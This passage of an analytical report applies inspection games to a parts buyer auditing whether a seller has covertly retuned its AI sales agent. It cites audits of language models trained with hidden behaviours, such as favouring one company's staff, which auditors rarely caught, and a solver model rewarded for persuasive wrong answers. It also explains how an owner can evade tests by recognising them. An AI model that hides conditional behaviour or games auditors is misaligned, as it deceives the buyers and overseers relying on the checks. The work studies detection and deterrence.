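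In one of the behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to employees of one company and behaves normally with everybody else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. The buyer has a similar problem, since it might not discover that an agent treats it differently from other customers.

Lamerton and Roger found even lower rates. Auditors who did not know whom the model favoured never detected the behaviour, even when they knew the condition that activated it. Auditors who knew the person but not the condition detected it in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model and the technique. A round can contain many attempts, which raises the chance of detection if the technique sometimes works. If each attempt independently succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds with probability 0.88.

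When an automated auditor was given both the person and the condition, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main trained models. But the smallest model produced similar-looking replies in 70% of conversations before that training, so the auditor would have flagged the unchanged version more often than the changed one.

Neither study gives a value of d that the parts buyer could adopt directly. *AuditBench* gives no false-alarm probability because every model in it has a hidden behaviour, and its investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have overtaken. The buyer also has an easier task than these auditors because it knows which behaviour matters, has records from before the change, and can observe a price without relying on the agent to disclose it. A value of d = 0.8 therefore seems reasonable for a price rise on every order,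 but the audits suggest a value near zero for a rise that applies only under a condition the buyer has not thought of.

Trial negotiations cost far more than text tests. At $1,000 a round, as in the running example, 25 negotiations cost $40 each, while 200 requests to a model cost a few cents. Chauvin and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a cheap, sensitive test could run often and trigger a closer investigation when it finds something. Suppose a text test catches 90% of retunings with 20% false alarms, and the buyer negotiates only after an alarm, with detection probability d = 0.8 and false-alarm probability a = 0.05. If the two tests' errors are independent, the combined false-alarm probability is only 0.01, and the buyer pays for negotiations with an honest seller in only 20% of rounds. But the detection probability falls to 0.72, and the combination misses every retuning that leaves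 the text unchanged.

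## The one-round game of testing and retuning

In each round, the parts buyer decides whether to spend $1,000 on trial negotiations. The tests waste that money if the seller has left the agent alone, but a buyer that skips them loses $20,000 if the seller has raised the minimum price. The seller also has to guess what the buyer will do, because retuning is profitable only when the buyer is unlikely to test.

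### The payoff table

The simplest model covers a single round and leaves out false alarms. The owner chooses whether to retune the agent, and the tester chooses whether to test it, without either seeing the other's choice. The table gives the expected payoffs in thousands of dollars.

| | Tester tests | Tester does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Owner retunes | owner −30, tester −5 | owner 10, tester −20 |
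| Owner leaves the agent alone | owner 0, tester −1 | owner 0, tester 0 |

When the owner retunes and the tester tests, each payoff is an average over the test's two possible results. The owner pays the penalty if the test detects the change and keeps the gain if it does not, for an average of (1 − d)G − dP = 2 − 32 = −30. The tester pays 1 for the tests and loses 20 if they miss the change, for an average of −c − (1 − d)L = −5. This assumes that after a detection, a refund covers the tester's loss and the tester does not profit from the rest of the penalty.

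No pair of certain choices is stable, for much the same reason as with Alice and Bobble. In every cell of the table, one side would rather have chosen differently. The seller does better to retune if the buyer does not test, and to stay honest if the buyer does. The buyer does better to test if the seller has retuned, and to save its money if the seller is honest.

### How often each side acts

A stable pair of strategies exists if both sides randomise. Let q be the probability that the tester tests in a given round, and p the probability that the owner retunes. The tester then catches a retuned agent with probability qd, and retuning gives the owner an average of

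(1 − qd)G − qdP = G − qd(G + P)

Leaving the agent alone gives the owner zero. The two choices are equally good when

qd = G/(G + P)

With G = 10 and P = 40, the right-hand side is 0.2. Since d is 0.8, the tester must test with probability q = 0.25.

For the tester, a round of tests costs c and prevents the loss L only if the owner has retuned and the test catches it, which happens with probability pd. Testing and not testing are equally good when pdL = c, or

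p = c/(dL)

With the running numbers, p is 1/16. The buyer would test every time if the seller retuned more often than this, and never if it retuned less often. Over a year of 36 full rounds, the buyer tests nine times and the seller retunes 2.25 times on average.

In *Inspection and crime prevention*, Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) interpret p as the share of violators in a large population whose members copy whatever seems to work for others. This is more natural than treating p as the probability that a given seller cheats, because companies do not usually decide at random whether to break a promise. On this reading, one seller in sixteen has retuned its agent at any given time, and the buyer does not know whether it is facing one of them.

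Deterrence in one round requires qd to be at least G/(G + P), which is 0.2 with the running numbers. Since the tester cannot test more often than every round, d itself must be at least 0.2. Avenhaus (2004) derives the same condition in *Applications of Inspection Games* for a state that has signed an arms-control treaty. In his version, the probability of missing a violation must be below 1/(1 + G/P), or 0.8 with the same numbers.

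If the tests cost more than they would save on average (c is greater than dL), the tester never tests and the owner retunes every time, however large the penalty. A seller can bring this about by overcharging less often. Suppose it charges the extra $4 on only one order in ten. The buyer would then lose $2,000 a round, and testing with 25 negotiations has a 0.08 probability of catching the change, so $1,000 of tests would save the buyer $160 on average. The buyer does better to accept the loss, and the seller keeps $1,000 a round at no risk.

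### Why a larger penalty means less testing

If the contract raises the penalty from 40 to 90, the probability of detection that makes the owner indifferent falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so the testing probability falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The retuning probability stays at 0.0625 because its formula, c/(dL), does not contain P.

The buyer gains nothing from the change. Working out its costs from the same payoffs gives this comparison:

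| | P = 40 | P = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the buyer tests | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Probability that the seller retunes | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Share of retunings that the buyer catches | 20% | 10% |
| Buyer's average spending on tests per round | $250 | $125 |
| Buyer's average loss from undetected retuning per round | $1,000 | $1,125 |

The total is $1,250 a round in both cases. Whatever the buyer saves on tests, it loses to retunings that it no longer catches.

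The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result known in a debate about crime. Gary Becker's 1968 economic model treats a criminal as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. If the chance is fixed, heavier punishment must reduce crime. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, instead treats crime as a game between criminals and police, who also respond to incentives. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for analysing a rational opponent as if it were a force of nature. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls the general pattern a strategic incentive effect, in which one side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

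The result depends on several premises, and each of them could fail for the buyer and the seller.

Both sides choose at the same time. The seller decides whether to retune without knowing whether the buyer will test in that round, and the buyer cannot see what the seller has done. This assumption fits tests run as trial negotiations that look like ordinary orders. If the buyer instead announces a testing rate and is bound by it, the assumption fails and the result changes.

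**The buyer saves money by not testing.** Suppose the penalty has just risen to 90 and the buyer still tests one round in four. Retuning now gives the seller 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10 on average, so the seller stops. The buyer is then paying to test an honest seller, so it tests less until retuning is worth the risk again. If tests were free, the buyer would have no reason to cut back. In Avenhaus's basic treaty model, which leaves out inspection costs for both sides, the inspected state complies in every equilibrium, as long as the inspector misses few enough violations.

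By the same reasoning, a cheaper test does reduce retuning in this model. If the buyer could get the same detection probability for $10 a round instead of $1,000, the retuning probability p would fall a hundredfold. A test with a higher detection probability d also reduces retuning, since p is inversely proportional to d.

**Each side knows the other's payoffs.** To choose q = 0.25, the buyer needs to know what the seller gains from retuning and what it would lose if caught. Suppose the gain is 15 but the buyer believes it is 10. At q = 0.25, retuning gives the seller an average of 15 − 0.2 × 55 = 4, so the seller retunes every round until the buyer realises its mistake. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, analysed one version in which neither side has complete information about the other and another with more than two strategies. In both, he found that penalties still change the behaviour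 of the police and leave crime unaffected. This gives the theory some support when the assumption fails, but it does little to help a buyer that has misjudged the seller's gain.

The penalty P is already above (1 − d)G/d, which is $2,500 here, so raising it further doesn't change the retuning probability. Below that threshold, retuning pays even when the buyer tests every round. Raising the penalty from $2,000 to $3,000 would therefore reduce the retuning probability from 1 to 0.0625.

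### Objections to the result

A more practical objection is that the buyer might receive the penalty. In the payoff table, catching the seller only saves the buyer from a loss. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version, the inspector also collects the penalty, and the violation probability becomes c/(d(L + P)) in the notation used here. This is about 0.021 with P = 40 and about 0.011 with P = 90. A larger penalty therefore reduces retuning in this version, because it gives the buyer a stronger reason to test.

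Avenhaus found the same pattern in ticket inspections on public transport. In his model the operator keeps the fines, and the share of passengers who travel without a ticket equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine. Fines should then exactly cover the cost of inspectors, but in 1997 the Munich city treasurer complained that they covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before being checked. A buyer whose test orders look unlike its real ones would have a similar problem.

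Punishment can also harm the party that imposes it. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) includes this harm in its model, and gives the example of a hospital whose heavy fines for privacy violations create a fearful workplace and lower productivity. Suppose the parts buyer loses a tenth of the penalty amount to legal fees and interrupted supplies each time it enforces the penalty. The retuning probability is then c/(d(L − 0.1P)), which rises from 0.078 to 0.114 when the penalty goes from 40 to 90. A larger penalty can therefore raise or lower the retuning probability, depending on how much the tester gains or loses by enforcing it. The parts buyer seems likely to be somewhere in between, since it might collect a contractual fine but gains nothing from the seller's lost orders elsewhere.

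Other critics questioned whether a single encounter between two players is the right model. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), William Bianco argued that the game should be repeated, and Peter Ordeshook argued that two players are too few. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, nevertheless judged that Tsebelis's critique of policy analysis had survived the commentaries on it. Bianco's and Ordeshook's objections both apply to the parts market. The buyer deals with the seller dozens of times a year, and the seller's other customers could also test the agent, although each would prefer that someone else paid for it.

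In the one-round game, the buyer cuts its testing as soon as the seller looks honest, because it considers only the current round. A buyer that considers later rounds may keep testing, since it knows that sellers will notice if it stops. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (2010), the economist Luciano Andreozzi modelled one long-lived inspector facing a population of short-sighted offenders. He found that a forward-looking inspector earns as much as one that can commit to an inspection probability in advance.

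Looking ahead may not always reduce violations. In the working paper of the same title, Andreozzi (2008) reported that a forward-looking inspector might tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one. The result also assumes that offenders do not plan. A seller with one important customer can plan as well as that customer can, and may commit no violations for several months in the hope that the customer will relax its testing.

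### What false alarms do to deterrence

The game so far has left out false alarms. In the running example, a round of tests flags an unchanged agent with probability a = 0.05. If the buyer treats every alarm as correct, an honest seller who is flagged incurs the full penalty. The average payoff from honesty then falls from zero to −qaP, which makes retuning relatively more attractive.

The owner is now indifferent when G − qd(G + P) = −qaP, which gives

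q = G/(d(G + P) − aP)

With the running numbers, this is 10/(40 − 2), or about 0.263. The buyer has to test slightly more often than before for the same deterrence. This formula adapts one of Avenhaus's, in which a false alarm costs the inspected party something but always less than a real detection. That assumption would be right if the buyer investigated each alarm before acting on it. If a false alarm cost the honest seller only $10,000, the testing probability would be 0.253, almost the same as with no false alarms.

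The effect is small here because the test flags a retuned agent sixteen times as often as an honest one. When the two probabilities are close, no realistic penalty is enough. Even if the tester tests every round, deterrence requires

(d − a)P ≥ (1 − d)G

The right-hand side is what the owner can expect to gain from retunings that the test misses. The left-hand side is the extra punishment it can expect because it retuned. With d = 0.8 and a = 0.05, a penalty of $2,700 is enough. With d = 0.10 and a = 0.08, the penalty has to be at least $450,000, which is 45 times the gain. If d equals a, no penalty works, because the owner can expect the same punishment whether or not it retunes. Lamerton and Roger's automated auditor would even have flagged their smallest model more often before its secret training than after it, so a penalty based on its verdicts would give the owner a reason to retune.

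The buyer can choose how many false alarms to tolerate. The next table uses the detection probabilities that 25 negotiations give at four thresholds, with the penalty at 40.

| False-alarm probability | Detection probability | Testing probability needed | Honest seller's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.36 | $140 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.26 | $530 |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.25 | $2,030 |
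| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.34 | $6,780 |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% hardly reduces how often the buyer needs to test, but it almost quadruples the honest seller's loss. At 50%, the buyer needs to test more often than at 20%, even though it catches nearly every retuning. An honest seller that expected to lose $2,030 a round would presumably ask for a higher price or refuse to be tested, but the model includes neither possibility.

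Suppose each false alarm also costs the buyer $20,000, perhaps because it drops a good supplier. Testing is then less attractive when the seller is probably honest, and the retuning probability that makes the buyer indifferent between testing and not testing rises from 0.0625 to 0.118. In Avenhaus's treaty model, inspections are free, but the inspector's loss from false alarms is enough to remove the equilibrium in which the inspected state always complies, because an inspector that was sure of compliance would stop inspecting to avoid making false accusations.

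Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) tested in a laboratory how people respond to the balance between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. A severe procedure combined with a non-monetary punishment reduced stealing the most. They suggest that lenient procedures and fines communicate less effectively that an act is wrong. That explanation relies on moral feeling, which the payoff table does not include. It probably applies less to a company setting an agent's minimum price than to a person deciding whether to steal.

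### What people do in the laboratory

The prediction that larger penalties reduce inspection and leave violations unchanged is easy to test with people. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experimental design for doing so. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports results from 196 participants at the University of Leipzig, who made 5,880 decisions.

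Half of the participants were potential thieves and first earned money in a knowledge quiz. In each of 30 periods, the computer grouped two of them with two inspectors. Each potential thief could take money from the other, which gave the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. Each inspector watched one of the potential thieves and could pay 5 points to find out whether that person had stolen. An inspector who discovered a theft received 10 points. The fine for a thief who was caught was 6 points in half of the periods and 25 in the rest. Some sessions began with the low fine and others with the high one, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the fine from the effect of experience.

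In equilibrium, inspectors should inspect 5/6 of the time under the low fine and 1/5 of the time under the high one, and people should steal half the time under both. In the experiment, the higher fine reduced both theft and inspection. *Crime and Punishment* (Rauhut, 2006), a set of slides on the same experiment, gives preliminary estimates that theft fell by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15. The theory predicted no change in theft and a fall of 63 points in inspection.

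The inspectors' slow reaction explains most of this. They inspected too much under the high fine and too little under the low fine, where theft was therefore profitable and people stole more than predicted. If inspectors check half the time, for example, theft earns 2 points on average with a fine of 6 and loses 7.5 points with a fine of 25. Rauhut and Junker simulated players who misjudge what others are doing and players who make random mistakes, and concluded that the participants did both. They think punishment deters people because people are not fully rational.

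The payments may have contributed. According to Rauhut's slides, a point was worth ten cents to a potential thief but only two cents to an inspector. An unnecessary inspection therefore cost the inspector only ten cents, so inspectors had little reason to think carefully. A company that spends $1,000 on each round of tests would probably notice sooner that it was testing too often, and its behaviour could be closer to the theory.

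A newer experiment separates what enforcers do from what potential offenders believe about them. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people recruited online into groups of three. The first member of each group could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. The second chose the probability of detecting this, from 25% at a cost of 75 points to 85% at a cost of 750. The sanction was between 100 and 1,900 points. Depending on the treatment, the second member chose it, the third member chose it, or the computer drew it at random. The first member saw the sanction but not the detection probability, much as a seller can read the penalty in a contract but does not know how often the buyer tests.

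Higher sanctions reduced taking. When a person had chosen the sanction, enforcers monitored more when it was higher, the opposite of what Tsebelis's argument predicts. When the computer had drawn it, monitoring did not depend on the sanction. Potential takers did not anticipate either response very well. On average, they expected about the same detection probability at every sanction level, because about a third thought higher sanctions went with more monitoring and another third thought the reverse.

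The finding about enforcers rests on few cases, since most people who could choose a sanction chose a low one. Among groups whose sanction was chosen, only four had the highest level and 23 the second highest. The enforcers were also protecting a charity's money instead of their own, so the experiment is not a direct test of the inspection game. It is more informative about the people being monitored, who seem to respond to a sanction they can see without working out how it affects the enforcer. If sellers reason the same way, a larger penalty would reduce retuning until they learned from experience that the buyer had begun to test less.

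### Two AI models trained against each other

AI models have also learned to play a game of this kind. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* describes a solver, which answers a question, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the answer. The solver gets some extra reward from misbehaving, for instance by giving a persuasive but wrong answer. The auditor gains reward for catching this, loses some for each check, and loses more if the answer it checked was good.

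The equilibrium has the same structure as in the game between the buyer and the seller. The auditor checks with a probability equal to the solver's extra reward divided by the difference between what the solver gets for a good verdict and for a bad one. With a perfect test, this corresponds to G/P rather than G/(G + P), because this solver keeps its extra reward even when caught. The probability that the solver misbehaves depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. Harsher punishment of the solver therefore leads to fewer checks, as it does with the buyer.

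The Princeton researchers who built this model point out that training will not generally bring the two AI models to the equilibrium. Training shifts each model's behaviour a little towards whatever currently earns more reward, rather than calculating a best response. Suppose the auditor checks slightly too often. The solver gradually misbehaves less, and the auditor then earns more reward by checking less. Once the checking rate falls below its equilibrium level, the solver earns more by misbehaving again, and as misbehaviour becomes more common, the auditor earns more by checking. The probabilities of checking and misbehaving therefore tend to circle the equilibrium without settling there.

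The researchers' solution is to keep changing the rewards. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small open model for programming. One copy, the solver, either wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, could write one test that it expected the program to fail. After each of 80 stages of training, a controller measured how well the pair had done on separate problems and picked one of eight sets of rewards for the next stage. It favoured the sets that had worked well recently but sometimes tried others.

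With the adaptive method, the share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The best alternative, which kept the rewards fixed, ended at 59.8%, so the adaptive method produced 52% fewer of these errors. Training the solver alone did not reduce the share, which ended at 62.2%.

Part of the reduction came from the adaptively trained solver declining to answer more often. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it gave wrong answers to 57% of the problems, against 84% for a solver trained with fixed rewards for correctness, but it also solved fewer problems. The researchers ran each method only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

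In their setting, one person supervises both AI models, sets their rewards and can check every program by running it. The buyer and seller in the parts market have no such supervisor, and this is the difference that matters most for deterrence. Each can change what the other gains or loses only through the contract, and the seller need not show anyone whether it has retuned the agent. The circling could still easily occur between two companies that learn from experience. After a year without an alarm, the buyer's managers will be tempted to cut the testing budget, and the seller may notice because it receives fewer odd little orders.

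## Detection delay and the timing of tests

In the one-round game, the buyer either catches a retuning within ten days or never does. But an agent retuned to hold out for $104 instead of $100 earns its owner an extra $1,000 a day until the buyer notices. If the penalty is $40,000, the seller has covered it after 40 days and profits from every further day, even if the buyer is certain to catch the change eventually. Deterrence then depends on how soon the buyer detects it.

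This assumes that the seller keeps what it earned before detection and also pays the penalty. The one-round game was stricter, since a detected retuning earned the seller nothing. A contract could require the seller to refund every overcharge, but then the buyer would have to show when the change began, and a test that flags the agent on day 60 is evidence only that it had changed by then.

### Why nuclear inspectors count days

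Nuclear inspectors faced this problem decades earlier. A state that diverts plutonium still needs time to turn it into a weapon, so the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect diversion early. It bases its inspections on the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, and the "conversion time", which is how long the state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a bomb.

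Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, distinguish two ways to define "early" detection. In a critical-time model, the inspector succeeds only by detecting the violation within a set period. In a model they call playing for time, the violator gains more with each day of delay, so earlier detection is always better. The parts seller fits the playing-for-time model. A seller that retunes its agent for one large tender would fit the critical-time model better, because the buyer needs to detect the change before signing the contract.

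Early models of inspection timing used only technical quantities such as dates and detection probabilities. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, payoffs became important when people asked whether inspections would induce a state to comply. That depends on what the state stands to gain, which inspectors can estimate only roughly. Some administrators at the agency nevertheless wanted a single technical standard for states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett said they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem". A buyer with several suppliers has the same difficulty, since a testing schedule that deters one supplier may be too slow to deter another that earns more from each day of cheating.

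Inspectors can use detection delay to plan their visits, for example to stores of spent reactor fuel. Each sealed cask in such a store holds 19 fuel elements, and each element contains about one significant quantity of plutonium, so a single broken seal matters. Inspectors can make surprise visits at three quarterly dates, and a full stocktaking follows at the end of the year. Avenhaus and Krieger calculate how many seals inspectors would need to check to keep the expected delay to six months in a store with 100 casks. Inspectors could visit once and check 84 seals, visit twice and check 50 each time, or visit three times and check 46 each time. The single visit needs the fewest checks in total, but 84 checks take seven hours, and a one-day visit leaves only two or three hours for checking seals. In practice, the agency does not optimise the frequency of visits this way, because governments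 agree on it.

### One test at an unknown time

The basic model of detection delay is Diamond's 1982 game. It grew out of research on machines that fail without anyone noticing, and Diamond replaced the machine with an opponent that chooses when to "fail". The tester has one test during a fixed period, and a thorough check at the end finds any violation with certainty. The owner chooses when to retune the agent and tries to maximize the delay before detection, while the tester tries to minimize it. In the simplest version, the test never errs and the owner does not notice the test.

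Suppose the period is 100 days and the buyer always tests on day 50. The seller can retune on day 0 and keep the gains until day 50, or retune just after the test and keep them until day 100. Either way it keeps the gains for 50 days, half the period. Any other fixed test day would make one of these options better for the seller.

The buyer can do better by choosing the day at random, but giving every day an equal chance is not the best choice. A seller that puts off its retuning by one day gives up a day of gains. It benefits from waiting only if the test falls on that day, because it can then retune without facing a test for the rest of the period. The buyer can make the seller indifferent between retuning now and waiting a day by setting the chance of a test on each day to one divided by the number of days left. That chance is 1% at the start, 2% on day 50 and about 2.7% on day 63, by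 which time the chances add up to 100%, so the buyer never tests later than that.

A seller that retunes on day 0 keeps its gains until the test, which comes 36.8 days later on average. The average delay is the same for any other starting day up to day 63. It is exactly 1/e of the period, where e, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms.

In equilibrium, the seller also randomises. It retunes immediately with probability 0.368 and otherwise picks a later day, so that the probability that it has retuned by day t is 36.8/(100 − t). This probability is 49% by day 25, 74% by day 50 and 100% just after day 63. The seller has no reason to wait longer, because fewer than 36.8 days would then remain before the final check. Against this strategy, the buyer gets the same average delay from any test day up to day 63, so it cannot shorten the delay by changing how it randomises.

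### What errors add to the delay

Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, added both kinds of error to Diamond's game. Their example is a factory that saves money by releasing sewage into a river, where the harm grows for as long as the inspector fails to notice. The final check still never errs. With a and d as before, the average delay as a share of the period is

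V = [a + d(1 − a)^((d + a)/a)] / (d + a)

With a = 0.05 and d = 0.8, the exponent is 17 and V is about 0.452. A retuning therefore lasts 45.2 days on average with one imperfect test in 100 days, compared with 36.8 days with one perfect test.

Missed detections cause nearly all of the increase. As a approaches zero, the formula reduces to e^(−d), which is 0.449 for d = 0.8. If the test never missed a retuning but still gave 5% false alarms, V would be only 0.372.

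False alarms matter because they reveal when the test took place. Rothenstein and Zamir assume that both sides can establish afterwards whether an alarm was justified. If it was false, the owner learns that the tester has just used its only test, and retunes immediately. A buyer that confronts an honest seller with every alarm would give the seller the same information. The buyer could avoid this by quietly repeating the test before confronting the seller, though the model does not allow a second test.

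### When a delay is short enough to deter

In Diamond's game the owner always retunes at some point, and the only question is when. Avenhaus and Krieger add the option of staying honest. The owner gains g for each day before detection and then pays the penalty P, while honesty earns it nothing. If D is the expected delay under the best strategies, the owner stays honest when gD is less than P, or

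D < P/g

With g = 1 and P = 40, in thousands of dollars, the expected delay must be below 40 days. The table applies this limit to the 100-day period. The last row is calculated as for the perfect test on day 50, except that the test has a one-in-five chance of missing a seller that retuned on day 0.

| One test in 100 days | Expected delay | Seller's profit after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random day, no errors | 36.8 days | −$3,200 |
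| Random day, a = 0.05 and d = 0.8 | 45.2 days | $5,200 |
| Day 50, no errors | 50 days | $10,000 |
| Day 50, d = 0.8 | 60 days | $20,000 |

Only the random test without errors deters the seller. To deter the seller with a test that makes errors, the buyer would need either a penalty of just over $45,200 or a more accurate test. At the same false-alarm probability, d would have to rise to about 0.93. If the change is a $4 rise on every order, this takes 39 trial negotiations instead of 25.

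The buyer can choose its test day without knowing P or g. Avenhaus and Krieger show that in many of these games, including the one with errors, the strategy that minimises the delay against a determined violator is also an equilibrium strategy when the owner prefers to comply. They call such a strategy robust. The buyer can therefore use the same random schedule whatever the seller's gain is, although it won't know whether the schedule is enough to deter the seller. In the one-round game, a buyer that underestimated the seller's gain tested too rarely, and the seller retuned every time.

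The comparison leaves out the cost of testing and the harm that false alarms do to an honest seller, and it treats the number of tests as fixed. If each false alarm carried the full penalty, an honest seller would pay an average of $2,000 over the period, so the condition would have to be stricter than D < P/g.

The certain check on day 100 is a bigger problem for the buyer of parts. Nuclear inspectors can count what is in the store, but the buyer can only test the agent from outside, and no such test is certain to detect a change. The buyer would need something like a contract that lets an independent auditor read the agent's instructions and records every 100 days. Without such a check, a retuning that the test misses continues into the next period. If the tests cannot detect that kind of change at all, the delay has no limit.

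The model also assumes that a violation stays visible once it has happened, as a broken seal does, but an owner can restore an agent's old instructions in a minute. The seller could raise its minimum price in the middle of the period and lower it again on day 99, and the final check would find nothing unless it covered past records as well as the current agent.

### Tests that the owner can count

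Rothenstein and Zamir call a test silent if the owner notices it only through a false alarm. The owner of an AI agent has a record of every message the agent has received, so a test is silent only if it looks ordinary in that record. Trial negotiations that end in real purchases may well pass as normal business. Hundreds of one-word requests would stand out, as would 25 negotiations in an afternoon that all break off just before agreement.

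In Diamond's game, a seller that recognises the test can always keep its gains for an average of at least half the 100-day period. If it retunes on day 0, it keeps them until the test. If it retunes just after the test, it keeps them from then until day 100. The two delays add up to 100 days, so however the buyer chooses the date, one of the two plans gives an average of at least 50. Choosing the date at random therefore gives the buyer no advantage over testing on day 50. Similarly, in Avenhaus and Krieger's solutions for inspections that the operator can observe, the best dates are fixed when inspectors can come at any time.

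Observing the tests sometimes helps the owner less than this, or not at all. In the fuel store with three possible dates, the expected delay with one perfect visit is 5.5 months if the operator has to plan without seeing the visit and 6 months if it can react. With two perfect visits, the expected delay is 4 months in both cases.

In Dresher's arms-control game, the tester has fewer tests than there are rounds, and the owner keeps count of the tests used. The owner can cheat in at most one round, and only a test in that same round catches it. This fits an AI agent whose owner restores the old price afterwards. Von Stengel (2016) solved a more general version recursively in *Recursive Inspection Games*, working backwards from the last round.

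In a game of three ten-day rounds, the buyer has one test that never errs. The seller gains $10,000 from an undetected retuning and loses $40,000 if caught. The game is zero-sum, so the buyer loses whatever the seller gains. If the buyer still has its test in the last round, it will use it, and the seller will stay honest. If the buyer has already used the test, the seller will retune without being caught.

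With two rounds left and the test still unused, the seller's payoffs are as follows.

| | Buyer tests now | Buyer saves the test |
|---|---|---|
| Seller retunes now | −40 | 10 |
| Seller waits | 10 | 0 |

If the buyer tests now with probability p, the seller's average payoff is 10 − 50p from retuning now and 10p from waiting. The seller is indifferent when p is 1/6, and its average payoff is then 10/6, or about 1.67.

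With three rounds left, only one of the four payoffs changes. If the seller waits and the buyer saves the test, they enter the two-round game, which is worth 1.67 to the seller instead of zero. Retuning now is still worth 10 − 50p, while waiting is worth 10p + 1.67(1 − p). These are equal when p is 1/7, which gives the seller an average payoff of 20/7, or about $2,860.

For one test in n rounds, von Stengel's formulas give a testing probability of 1/(n + P/G) in the first round and an average payoff to the seller of G(n − 1)/(n + P/G). With n = 3 and P/G = 4, they give the same 1/7 and 20/7. Over the three rounds, the buyer tests with probability 1/7 in each of the first two rounds and 5/7 in the third. The buyer usually has to save the test for the end, because the seller is free to cheat once the test has been used. The seller retunes with probability 1/7 in round one and, if the test is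 still unused, with probability 1/6 in round two. Once it has seen the buyer use the test, it retunes immediately.

If the seller could not tell when the buyer tested, the buyer could choose each round for the test with probability 1/3. A single retuning would then earn the seller $10,000 two times out of three and cost it $40,000 otherwise, an average loss of about $6,700. The same test and penalty therefore deter only a seller that cannot recognise the test. Raising the penalty reduces the counting seller's gain, but never to zero, because that seller can always wait until the test is over.

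In practice, the buyer does not know whether the seller has already cheated in a round without a test. Von Stengel shows that the buyer does not need to know this in the game, because the best testing probabilities depend only on how many rounds and tests remain. However, this solution assumes perfect tests. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that when a test can miss a retuning, the seller knows that a test has taken place, but the buyer does not know whether a clean result means compliance or a missed violation.

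### Random tests and regular tests

A buyer that expects to deal with a seller for years needs a pattern of test dates instead of a single one. Most inspection programmes either choose dates at random or announce them well ahead. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, derive conditions under which each approach is best.

In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes over time. The firm can make high quality more likely by making an effort that nobody else sees. Inspections reveal its current quality to the public, and the firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. The regulator pays for each inspection and wants the firm to make full effort throughout.

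If inspections serve only to motivate the firm, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance every day. A firm that knows the date of the next inspection has little reason to make an effort until shortly before it. But if the regulator also values knowing the firm's quality, inspecting again soon after the last inspection is wasteful because little is likely to have changed. Regular reviews are best when information is the main purpose.

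When both purposes matter, the best policy combines fixed and random timing. The regulator leaves a firm alone for a fixed time after each inspection, called a holiday. When the holiday ends, it inspects some firms immediately and puts the others in a pool, from which it draws at random at a constant rate. Varas and colleagues note that restaurant hygiene programmes typically use random inspections, whereas American aviation rules require aircraft checks at regular intervals.

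The parts buyer tests both to discourage the seller from retuning and to decide what prices to offer. Discouraging retuning seems more important, since the seller has a strong motive to cheat and can do so in a minute, and this favours random tests.

This argument is weaker when misconduct leaves lasting evidence. Suppose each inspection can uncover anything that has happened since the previous one, as an auditor can find an old false invoice. Knowing the inspection date then doesn't reveal a safe time for misconduct, because the next inspection will expose it. If misconduct does not affect how long the relationship lasts, and inspections never miss the evidence, regular and random inspections can give the same incentives at the same cost.

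Randomizing inspection dates becomes more useful when misconduct hastens a visible breakdown, as when a bank takes hidden risks that lead to default. Such a bank may collapse before a distant inspection arrives, so that inspection does little to deter it. Suppose misconduct causes a breakdown at a rate of 5% a day. An inspection on day 20 would find the bank still operating only 37% of the time. An inspection that is equally likely on day 1 or day 39 has the same average date but would find the bank still operating 55% of the time. Random dates deter the bank more because some of them are very early, when it is unlikely to have failed yet.

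Regular audits can be cheaper than random ones, however, when honest work ends a project early. A start-up that invests its funds properly may succeed before the next audit, while one that diverts the money is still there when the auditor arrives. Randomizing the audit dates then raises the cost of auditing honest firms more than it deters dishonest ones.

Another reason to leave time between inspections is that they are imperfect. If misconduct leaves traces only now and then, a firm that passes an inspection today would almost certainly pass another tomorrow, because few new traces could have appeared. So even where random inspections are best, the cheapest policy includes a pause after each inspection. When the pause ends, the inspector may inspect immediately, with some fixed probability. Otherwise, the next inspection comes at a random time, with the same chance of starting at each moment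 until it happens. If misconduct hastens a breakdown only slightly, the benefit of spacing outweighs the benefit of surprise, and inspections at regular intervals are best.

A retuned sales agent seldom causes a breakdown that anybody would notice. The $4 rise is profitable because the orders keep coming. Only in this respect does the agent fit the case for regular inspections, which also depends on lasting evidence. A test from outside measures only how the agent behaves that day, and an owner that knows the date can restore the old price for the day. The buyer should therefore choose its test dates at random unless it can inspect past records.

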